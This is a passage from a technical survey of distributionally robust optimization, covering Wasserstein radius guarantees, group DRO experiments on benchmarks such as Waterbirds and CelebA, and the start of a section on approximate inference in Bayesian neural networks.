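Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the first guarantee of this kind for Wasserstein sets. They call the worst-case loss a certificate for the model's performance on new data. They assume that the n training examples are independent draws from P, and that P has light tails: E_P[exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ)] must be finite for some a > 1, so that very large values are extremely rare. Bounded data always satisfy this. For data with d dimensions (d ≠ 2) and any ε up to 1, a theorem from probability theory then gives

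Prob(W(P, P̂) ≥ ε) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^max(d,2))

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n. The developer sets the right-hand side equal to an acceptable probability of failure β, such as 5%, and solves for the radius. For large enough n,

ε = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(d,2))

With probability at least 1 − β, the set with this radius contains P. Every model's worst-case loss is then at least as high as its expected loss under P. This includes the model the developer selects after looking at the data, even though that model's average training loss is usually lower than its expected loss under P.

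For d of 3 or more, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as much data. That is 8 times as much at d = 3 and 1,024 times at d = 10, where 10,000 records would have to become about 10 million. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, where d = 784, it is about 10²³⁶ times. The radius shrinks so slowly because points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart. A new draw from P is usually a long way from the nearest training example, and turning P̂ into P means moving probability across those gaps. According to the review *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), this rate is essentially the best possible for a set that has to contain P.

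All of this covers only sampling error. To cover a shift of size s as well, the developer can use the radius ε + s, because the distance from P̂ to Q is at most the distance from P̂ to P plus the distance from P to Q. The formula gives ε, but the developer has to assume a value for s.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the formula in practice because it makes the model too conservative. The known constants give a larger radius than necessary, the bound may hold even when P lies outside the set, and the formula ignores what the training data look like. They recommend cross-validation or bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the training data) instead, but their theorem does not cover a radius chosen this way.

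### Avoiding the dependence on dimension

A set that contains P protects against sampling error for every loss function of limited slope, but a developer needs protection only for the losses of the models she might train, so a smaller radius can be enough.

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) reviews earlier proofs that a radius of order 1/√n suffices. Such a radius halves when the amount of data quadruples, in any dimension. Some of these proofs hold only as n goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, while others hold for finite samples but only for special problems such as linear regression and classification. Gao extends the finite-sample result to general losses, under conditions on P and on how the loss varies. Under his bound, the true loss can still exceed the worst-case loss by a small term of order 1/n, ignoring logarithms.

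Azizian and colleagues remove this gap, and their radius need not shrink as n grows, which is what allows it to cover shift. In exchange they assume bounded data and losses that are twice differentiable in the data. That rules out most modern neural networks, because the common activation function ReLU, max(0, z), has a kink at zero. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, prove an exact bound on the loss under P that includes ReLU networks. They require the following:

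- the training examples are independent draws from P;
- the data and the network's weights lie in closed, bounded sets, and the loss is continuous (for networks, they use the stronger condition that its slope is limited);
- the critical radius is greater than zero;
- n is large enough.

The critical radius is the average distance the adversary must move the data to bring every point to where the model's loss is highest, taken for the model that requires the least movement. Once the radius reaches that size, at least one model's worst-case loss equals its highest loss on any possible data point, regardless of the training data. The theorem of Azizian and colleagues therefore covers only radii below half the critical radius, and a developer who expects a larger shift cannot use it.

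A critical radius of zero is easy to produce by accident. Logistic regression with all weights at zero has a loss of log 2 on every example, so every example is already a worst case. Le and Malick exclude this model by keeping the weights of linear models away from zero. Large networks often reach zero loss on the training data, but this does not violate the condition, because the critical radius depends on P and not on the sample.

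The amount of data required is a more serious obstacle for neural networks. The theorem requires a radius above α/√n and more than 16α²/ρ_crit² examples, where ρ_crit is the critical radius. If the highest possible loss is 1, α is greater than 48·I, where I measures how varied the losses in the model class are. The developer then needs more than 36,864·I²/ρ_crit² examples. For a network with p weights, Le and Malick give I as proportional to √p, so this minimum grows in proportion to the number of weights. The theorem thus replaces a dependence on the dimension of the data with a dependence on the size of the model. It is unlikely to give a usable number for the many networks that have more weights than training examples.

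### What the optimiser has to get right

These bounds hold for all models in the class at once, so the certificate is valid for whichever network training produces. If training stops at a mediocre network, the certificate is higher than it could have been.

An incomplete search for the worst distribution is more dangerous, because the certificate then understates the worst-case loss. The regularisation formula avoids this problem for linear classifiers, and with predefined groups the developer only has to compare a few average losses. The problem can still occur for neural networks with Wasserstein sets, because gradient steps may not find the position where an example does most damage to the objective.

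Designs that avoid moving the data can also have this problem. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) trains one network as the model and another as the adversary, and notes that the resulting game can have several local equilibria. In the data-fusion method of Şen and colleagues, even deciding whether any distribution lies in all the sets can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. When the model is a neural network, their training method finds only approximate stationary points, where small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement.

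### When DRO and ERM choose the same classifier

A valid certificate need not change which model the developer deploys. Hu and colleagues prove that, when every loss is 0 or 1, classifiers with a worst-case error below 100% over the same φ-divergence set rank in the same order by worst-case error as by ordinary error. If a classifier's worst-case error is 100%, so is that of every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary error. A developer who uses worst-case error to choose, say, the strength of a regularisation penalty will therefore choose the setting that is best without any shift.

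DRO can select the classifier that does worse when group proportions shift. Suppose group B is 10% of the data. Classifier C gets every member of B wrong and everyone else right, while classifier D gets 12% of each group wrong. With a KL radius of 0.0444 nats, the worst-case error is 20% for C and 22.7% for D, so DRO selects C, as ERM does. But if B's share doubles to 20%, a shift of exactly this size, C's error rises to 20% while D's stays at 12%. D's worst case is higher only because the adversary can increase the weight of each of D's errors individually, even if they have nothing in common.

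In training, developers replace the 0-1 loss with a smoother one, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues have two results for this case. One is that DRO has a solution that gives each input its most probable label under P, as ERM would. This result assumes that the developer knows P, that the model can represent any function, and that φ is differentiable. The loss must also be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it without limits on the model gives the most accurate classifier, and it must depend only on the margin or, with several classes, treat all classes alike.

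The other result applies to finite data and to models that output a single number, including neural networks for binary classification. Any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to examples with high losses. If the original margin loss is convex and calibrated, the steeper one is too under a mild condition that always holds for the KL divergence, so DRO then amounts to ERM with a loss more sensitive to outliers.

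Despite this second result, DRO may still pick a better classifier for some shifts when the model cannot represent every function, because two different losses can then lead to two different classifiers. Hu and colleagues show only that such an improvement in the error rate is not guaranteed. Their argument also does not carry over to regression, where the developer cares about the same loss in training and in use.

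### The remedy and its test

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to an adversary who can choose a separate weight for every example. Their remedy is for the user to sort the training data into categories, by label, subtype, or time and place of collection, and to assume that only the categories' shares will change. The adversary then has one weight per category. For the χ²-divergence and a radius δ that is not too large, the worst-case error becomes

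R + √δ · √(Σ p_z (R_z − R)²)

where R is the overall error, R_z the error in category z and p_z its share. The second term measures how unevenly the errors fall. With δ = 0.5 and the two groups as categories, the worst-case error is 0.10 + 0.71 × 0.30 = 31% for classifier C and 12% for classifier D, so DRO now prefers D.

They compared the methods with linear models on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary error, followed by the worst-case error over changes in the categories' shares, both as percentages.

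| Dataset (categories) | ERM | DRO, one weight per example | DRO, one weight per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (labels) | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Satimage (labels) | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| Letter (subtypes) | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
| MNIST (subtypes) | 13.3 / 22.6 | 13.7 / 23.2 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

In nine of the 12 comparisons, DRO with one weight per example had a higher worst-case error than ERM. DRO with one weight per category had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 comparisons, but a higher ordinary error in 11. However, the test used the same categories and radius as the training, so it shows how well the method works when the user has guessed the form of the shift correctly.

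### Over-conservatism and the replies to it

A model can be over-conservative because the radius is too large or because the set contains distributions that would never occur. Le and Malick bound how much a large radius can raise the certified value. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and the radius ρ is well below the critical one, the certified value is, with high probability, at most L(ρ + α/√n) above the true loss under P. With L = 2, ρ = 0.1 and α/√n = 0.05, the certified value could be up to 0.30 too high if no shift occurs.

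Reducing the radius does not remove implausible distributions. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* explains that the radius of a divergence set limits how much probability the adversary can move, but not which examples receive it. The adversary may choose mislabelled examples scattered through the data, which have high losses but form no real group. The method therefore allows only simple reweighting rules, assuming that real groups among examples with the same label differ in simple features such as background or lighting. No simple rule separates randomly mislabelled examples from the rest, so the adversary cannot concentrate on them. The method also does not require the developer to label any groups.

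Predefined groups give the adversary even less freedom, but they provide no guarantee for a group that nobody defined. Jo and colleagues add that a small group's sample may represent the group badly. Their set lets the groups' shares change and the data within each group move, by up to ε/√n_g for a group with n_g examples. The data in a group of 100 can therefore move ten times as far as the data in a group of 10,000. They measure this distance in the network's last hidden layer, where distances reflect an image's content better than pixel distances do. But that layer changes during training, so a developer cannot work out in advance which photographs a given ε would cover, and has to tune ε.

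Each of these restrictions removes distributions from the set, which lowers the certified loss but makes it less certain that the set still contains Q. Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on what the developer knows about likely shifts, and data from several sources can add to that knowledge. Şen and colleagues keep only the distributions consistent with every source. When they trained a classifier from noisy summary statistics, this roughly halved the gap to the best achievable performance, compared with using a single source's set. They also describe methods that give older samples less weight to allow for drift, and one that estimates the centre and radius of a Wasserstein set from several source distributions when there are no target data.

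Suppose a developer trains on data from one hospital, measures the Wasserstein distance from those data to equally large samples from five others, and uses the largest distance as the radius. If the five hospitals and the next one are like random draws from the same population, the chance that the next one's sample lies further away than all five is at most one in six. The calculation does not apply to a change that affects every hospital at once, such as a new scanner they all buy in the same year.

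## Training neural networks for the worst group

In group DRO the developer chooses groups instead of a radius. She divides the training data into m groups, for example by hospital or by combination of label and background, and trains for the worst mixture of them. If P_g is the distribution of group g, the ambiguity set is

𝒰 = {Σ q_g P_g : q_g ≥ 0, Σ q_g = 1}

Let L_g be the model's expected loss on group g. The loss on a mixture is Σ q_g L_g, a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture is always a single group. The set contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst-case loss is just the largest of m averages, and the training problem becomes

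min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights. The developer has to know the group of every training example. The finished network takes only the input, so nobody has to know the group of a new case.

### How the algorithm moves weight between groups

One way to solve this problem is to find the worst group at each step and train on it. An earlier algorithm for language models worked like this, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

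1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for each, and pick a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the loss is the network's loss on that example and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Change the network by a gradient step that lowers the loss on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

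Developers use batches of examples, so one step can update the weights of several groups. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.1 and 0.9, and η is 1. The weights become 0.5 × exp(0.1) = 0.553 and 0.5 × exp(0.9) = 1.230. Dividing by their sum, 1.782, gives 0.31 and 0.69. In the next gradient step, the second group's loss therefore counts a little more than twice as much as the first's.

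If the losses did not change, the second group's weight would reach 98% after five updates. Normally the group's loss falls as the network trains on it, and once that loss is below the first group's, weight shifts back to the first group. The weights stop changing when the losses are equal. However, some groups have a high loss that no network can reduce, perhaps because their labels are noisy. The weight of such a group keeps growing, and the network ends up training almost entirely on examples from which it can learn little more.

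When the loss is a convex function of the network's weights, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks like 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so only experiments support using the algorithm on them. Its training time differed from that of ERM by less than 5% for the same number of passes over the data.

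### When a network fits every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets in which an irrelevant clue usually predicts the label. They trained a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT, a language model, on the text dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
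| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where the sentence follows and contains a negation |

Waterbirds consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. A network that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly but misclassifies every waterbird on land. Each group is a combination of label and clue, here bird type and background, so each image dataset has four groups and MultiNLI has six.

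Each cell of the next table gives the worst-group test accuracy in percent, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until the network fits the training data | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

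With standard settings, DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, in every group. When every training loss is zero, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both zero, so a network that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for DRO. The DRO algorithm also stops updating, because each group's weight is multiplied by exp(0) = 1 and the gradients vanish. On CelebA, the ERM network classified 99.9% of the worst group, blond men, correctly in training but 41.1% in testing, because it had memorised the training examples without learning to recognise other blond men.

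On Waterbirds, however, DRO was 16.9 points better, even though both networks reached 100% training accuracy in every group. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and the group weights early in training presumably influenced which one the algorithm found.

DRO worked much better when regularisation kept the network from fitting every training example. One method was to raise the penalty on large weights to 1,000 times its usual value on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds, though stronger penalties did not help BERT. The other was to stop training early, after one pass over the data for the image networks and three for BERT. A restricted network has to make some errors in training, and the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network trained with ERM classified 35.7% of its worst group correctly in training, compared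 with 97.5% for the network trained with DRO. The restriction also made training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, so most of DRO's advantage carried over to new images.

Comparing ERM and DRO within a row of the table overstates the benefit of DRO, because the same restrictions make ERM worse. A developer who cared about the worst group would not use an ERM network that classifies only 6.7% of it correctly. It is fairer to compare DRO with early stopping to the best ERM figure for each dataset. The gain then falls from 79.3 to 26.0 points on Waterbirds and from 63.3 to 47.2 on CelebA, and stays at 11.7 on MultiNLI.

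Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps prioritising the small group after the raw losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

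### How much simple rebalancing achieves

A developer who knows the groups could also train with ERM while sampling equally often from each group. This fixes the group weights in advance instead of letting an adversary choose them. Sagawa and colleagues compared all three methods, choosing the penalty and stopping time for each by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the standard deviation due to the size of the test set.

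| Dataset | ERM | ERM with equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of DRO's gain. The remaining gaps of 3.4 and 5.6 points are at most about twice the uncertainty of the comparison. The evidence for DRO is clearest on MultiNLI, where equal sampling did slightly worse than plain ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. DRO weights groups by loss rather than size, and the smallest group is not always the hardest. Compared with plain ERM, DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

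Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, there is always a fixed weighting of the data for which the DRO solution is among the models with the lowest weighted loss, although finding that weighting requires solving the DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the DRO solution is a compromise with a loss of at most 0.6 on both. Under every possible weighting, the model with the lowest weighted loss does well on one point but has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

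Developers can also rebalance the groups after ordinary training. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the usual way and then retrains only its last layer on equal numbers from each group. Jo and colleagues report that DFR reached 90.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, against 90.6% for group DRO, and had higher average accuracy (97.0% against 92.7%). The ordinary network had evidently learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds, and only its last layer relied too much on the backgrounds. On the worst CelebA group, however, DFR reached only 80.7%, against 89.3% for group DRO.

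### Why the gains may not reach new domains

In these experiments, the test set contained the same groups as the training set. A deployed model often meets a group that was absent, such as a new hospital. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, trained 1,330 image models on datasets of both kinds. They started from seven networks that differed in design and in how other researchers had pretrained them. Four of their five datasets come from WILDS, including:

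- Waterbirds, where they measured accuracy on the worst group;
- FMoW, the satellite images of land use, where they measured accuracy in the worst region of the world;
- Camelyon17, which consists of tissue slides, where they trained on three hospitals and measured accuracy in detecting tumours at another.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven starting networks. The last column shows how much ERM's result depended on the starting network.

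| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.5 | 88.0 | 76.3–88.5 |
| FMoW | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.5–39.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 85.5–93.9 |

The ERM networks used standard data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and, on Waterbirds, equal sampling. Group DRO still beat them by 5.5 points on Waterbirds, but by only 0.3 on the other two datasets, where the choice of starting network made a much larger difference. Even on Waterbirds, that choice could matter as much as the training objective. Pretraining a vision transformer on 14 million labelled images instead of 1.3 million raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.3% to 88.5%, while switching to group DRO without the extra pretraining raised it to 87.0%.

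With WILDS's default networks, Liu and colleagues list lower accuracy for group DRO than for ERM without augmentation: 30.8% against 34.8% in FMoW's worst region and 68.4% against 70.8% at the new hospital. The hospital figures are uncertain by about 7 points, so only the FMoW gap is informative. Liu and colleagues also note that ERM was a strong baseline in DomainBed, an earlier set of benchmarks in which a network trained on some kinds of image, such as paintings and clip art, must recognise the same objects in another kind.

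A new hospital is generally not a mixture of the old ones, so it lies outside the ambiguity set and the worst-group loss does not bound the loss there. Suppose a tumour detector has a loss of 0.10 at hospital A and 0.30 at hospital B, because B's patients have more borderline tumours. Group DRO gives B's slides more weight in training. If hospital C uses a different stain, the extra training on borderline tumours does not help the network handle C's colours.

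Waterbirds is a more favourable case. The worst group is hard because the network relies on the background, which also changes in the test. A network trained to classify by the bird itself should still work on backgrounds that were not in the training data. Gains on known groups are therefore likely to carry over to a new domain if it differs from the training groups in the same way that those groups differ from each other. The developer has to judge whether this condition holds.

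Group DRO did not help on FMoW, even though the regions in the test were present in training. The test images come from later years, so each region's data had changed. Africa also had only 1,582 training images, against 34,816 for Europe, and giving the African images more weight does not add new ones.

Results on tabular data are no better. Gardner and colleagues tested group DRO in TableShift, using a plain neural network and treating the training domains as groups. They ran it on nine of the ten tasks with more than one training domain, leaving out the tenth because it had over 700 schools as domains, too many to be practical. Average accuracy after the shift was 79.1% for group DRO, 79.5% for a plain network with ERM and 81.8% for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. Group DRO did better than the ERM network on one task, equally well on three and worse on five. The accuracy of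 both networks was about 4 points lower on new domains than on familiar ones.

Gardner and colleagues then combined group DRO with three stronger kinds of network on five tasks, and found little or no evidence that this reduced the loss of accuracy under shift. Developers cannot use group DRO to train CatBoost and similar tree methods, because these are not differentiable.

TableShift's model selection may have put DRO at a disadvantage. Gardner and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method and kept the one with the highest overall accuracy on familiar domains, whereas Sagawa and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy. This may explain why group DRO did so badly on one task when Gardner and colleagues used the two labels as groups. The task is to predict whether people with low incomes have public health insurance, and the share who have it rises from 22.4% in the familiar data to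 63.6% in the shifted data. Group DRO over labels should help with this kind of change, but its accuracy fell to 36.4%, compared with 61.2% for the ERM network. A model that predicts "no" for everyone would score 77.6% before the shift and 36.4% after it, and both match the reported figures. Selection by overall accuracy would have favoured such a model over a more balanced one with slightly lower accuracy on the familiar data.

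### Missing and wrong group labels

Before using group DRO, someone has to work out which attribute might mislead the network and record it for every training example. The method can still help when the recorded attributes are slightly wrong. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of the gender labels, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which increased the number of groups to 64. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it was given the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick is closely related to gender, so the experiment does not show what happens when the developer has no attribute related to the misleading one.

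Other methods try to find the groups from the data. Jo and colleagues compare several:

- JTT ("just train twice") trains an ordinary network, takes the examples with high losses as a stand-in for the minority groups, and trains a second network that gives them more weight;
- GIC compares the training data with a reference dataset to find the misleading feature;
- SSA uses a small set of examples with known groups to predict the groups of the rest, then runs group DRO.

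The table gives their worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels for the training data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| JTT | No | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| GIC | No | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| SSA | No | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.6 | 89.3 |

The best of these methods come within 2 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and match it on CelebA. On these benchmarks, developers can do without group labels for most of the data. They usually still need some examples with group labels, either to infer the groups or to choose settings and a stopping time, which researchers commonly choose by worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

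The validation set for Waterbirds makes this choice easier than it would be in practice. Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water in the validation images, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups. With the training set's proportions, only about 14 of the roughly 1,200 validation images would have shown waterbirds on land, and one more mistake would have changed that group's measured accuracy by 7 points. They acknowledge that tuning with such a set would be harder and noisier. Selection by worst-class accuracy, which did well in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, doesn't need group labels but still requires accurate measurements for rare classes.

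### When the data within a group change

Even with correct labels, group DRO relies on each group looking the same in use as it did in training. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing only the smallest group. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, and DFR's fell from 80.7% to 50.3%.

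Their own method, which lets the data within each group move a limited distance, reached 72.1%. At each step, it moves an example's representation in the last hidden layer in the direction that raises the loss. If the representation moves further than the group's limit, the method pulls it back to that limit. It then updates the group weights and the network as usual, using the higher loss. Its average accuracy was 91.3%, about one percentage point lower than group DRO's.

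The advantage was smaller on Waterbirds, where the only waterbirds on land in Jo and colleagues' training data were waterfowl such as ducks, and the test used seabirds. Group DRO reached 91.7% and their method 93.7%. Both did better than on the original dataset, which Jo and colleagues attribute to the original labels wrongly counting three landbird species as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the unshifted data, 3.5 points more than before. The wrong labels had therefore lowered group DRO's score more than the change from waterfowl to seabirds did.

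Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, follow a similar plan but move the inputs themselves, with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance within each group. They tested it on Adult, a set of census records, by predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The six groups combined three categories of race with the two income labels. All levels of education were equally common in the training data, while the test data had the natural proportions. Worst-group accuracy over ten trials was:

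- 8% for ERM;
- 3% for Wasserstein DRO without groups;
- 56% for group DRO;
- 61% for the new method.

The results varied between trials by about 4 points for group DRO and 6 for the new method, so their ranges overlap. The new method also takes a lot of computation, because each network update requires 100 gradient steps per training example to find the harmful changes. Since the groups separate people by income label, random guessing would give about 50% accuracy in each group. Both group methods avoid ERM's very low accuracy on high earners from small groups, but neither does much better than random guessing on the worst group.

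## How a Bayesian neural network makes a prediction

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from many settings of its weights, whereas every training method described so far produces a single setting. Gillis and Trappenberg credit David MacKay (1992) and Radford Neal (1995) with first developing this approach.

### From prior to prediction

The developer starts with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that does not depend on the training data. A common choice is a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance for every weight. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. For independent examples it is a product:

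p(D|w) = Π p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w)

Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw

The prediction for a new input x is the Bayesian model average:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

Suppose only three weight settings were possible, all equally probable under the prior.

| Setting | Likelihood | Posterior | Probability of "dog" for a new image |
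|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The model average gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the single setting with the highest posterior density, here setting 1, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The MAP prediction leaves out the other two settings, which make "dog" unlikely and together have 60% of the posterior probability.

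Ordinary regularised training looks for the MAP solution, because

ŵ = argmax [log p(D|w) + log p(w)]

The first term is the logarithmic loss on the training data with its sign reversed. If the prior is normal with variance α², the second term is −‖w‖²/(2α²) plus a constant, which is the usual penalty on large weights. A developer who trains with this penalty has therefore chosen a prior, but keeps only the weights at the peak of the posterior. Those weights can be unrepresentative, because a much wider region of weights with lower posterior density may contain far more of the probability.

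For any one w, the developer can compute p(D|w) p(w) with one pass over the training data. The difficulty is the integrals, which run over every possible w. A network's output depends on its weights in too complicated a way for the integrals to have a formula, and numerical integration on a grid is hopeless: ten values for each of only 20 weights would require evaluating 10²⁰ networks. However, p(D) does not depend on w, so it drops out of the gradient of the log posterior, as Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, points out. An algorithm can therefore work out which changes to the weights raise the posterior density without knowing the density itself. Most approximations use this to obtain M weight settings, then replace the integral with an average:

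p(y|x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y|x, wₘ)

They differ mainly in where the M settings come from.

### Sampling from the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps using the surface's gradient, and proposes the end point as the next sample. Because the simulation is slightly inaccurate, the algorithm accepts the proposal with a probability chosen to correct this error, and otherwise repeats the current sample. As the chain grows, the distribution of its samples approaches the posterior.

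Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each using the gradient over all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains from different starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 720 in total. Making a prediction with this model requires storing all 720 sampled networks, running the input through each and averaging the results. For some test images, samples from the same chain switched between giving the true label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0, so the average over overconfident networks can be much less confident than any of them.

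HMC would sample from the exact posterior if the chain ran forever, but no one can prove that a finite chain has found all the important regions. Izmailov and colleagues looked for signs of missed regions by comparing the variation between chains with the variation within them. The two were similar enough for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but clearly not for some individual weights. Chains can differ in their weights and still give the same predictions, for example when two hidden units are swapped together with their connections.

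They also used HMC to test how much the prior matters. The network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 86.6% accuracy under a normal prior, and 86.3% and 86.9% under two alternatives. They conclude that the network's architecture influences which functions are plausible more than the prior over weights does.

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) avoids going through the whole training set at every step. It estimates the gradient of the log posterior from a small batch of examples and adds random noise:

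w ← w + (ε/2) ĝ + √ε z

Here ĝ is the estimated gradient, ε the step size and z a vector of standard normal noise. Without the noise, this would be ordinary training towards the MAP solution. The noise keeps the weights moving, and they spend more time where the posterior density is higher. The developer saves the weights at intervals and predicts as with HMC. Izmailov and colleagues saved 900 networks over 9,000 passes through the data. SGLD's samples come from a distribution that differs somewhat from the posterior, because SGLD omits the accept-or-reject step and the choice of batch adds further noise.

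### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The developer picks a family of simple distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior, measured by KL(q, p(w|D)). This divergence contains the unknown p(D), but

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q, p(w)) + KL(q, p(w|D))

The left-hand side is the same for every q, so minimising the last term is equivalent to maximising the sum of the first two, both of which the developer can estimate. This sum is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It is higher when the networks drawn from q fit the data better, and lower when q is further from the prior.

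The most common family, called mean-field, gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. The developer stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, twice as many numbers as for an ordinary network. To make a prediction, she draws several sets of weights from these distributions, runs the input through the network with each set, and averages the outputs.

The independence assumption discards correlations, which can make q far too narrow. For example, the data may determine the sum of two weights but not the individual weights, so that each has a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99. The best mean-field fit then gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.14. Wider distributions would put probability on pairs with the wrong sum, which KL(q, p(w|D)) penalises heavily.

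This divergence also penalises q very little for missing a region. If the posterior has two equal peaks far apart, a q that matches one and misses the other has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.693, no matter how far away the other is. A single normal distribution that covers both also covers the improbable weights between them, so its divergence grows with the distance. The best q then covers only one peak, and the prediction leaves out the networks at the other.

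Monte Carlo dropout is a form of variational inference that takes relatively little computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the hidden units at each step to prevent overfitting. Developers normally turn it off after training. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running each input through the network several times with different units switched off, and averaging the outputs. The developer stores only one network, but the networks left after switching off different units all share its weights, so they stay close to a single solution. The dropout rate sets both the strength of the regularisation and how much the outputs disagree, so a developer who raises it to reduce overfitting also changes the reported uncertainty.

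The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, describe its steps:

1. Train the network as usual to find the MAP solution ŵ.
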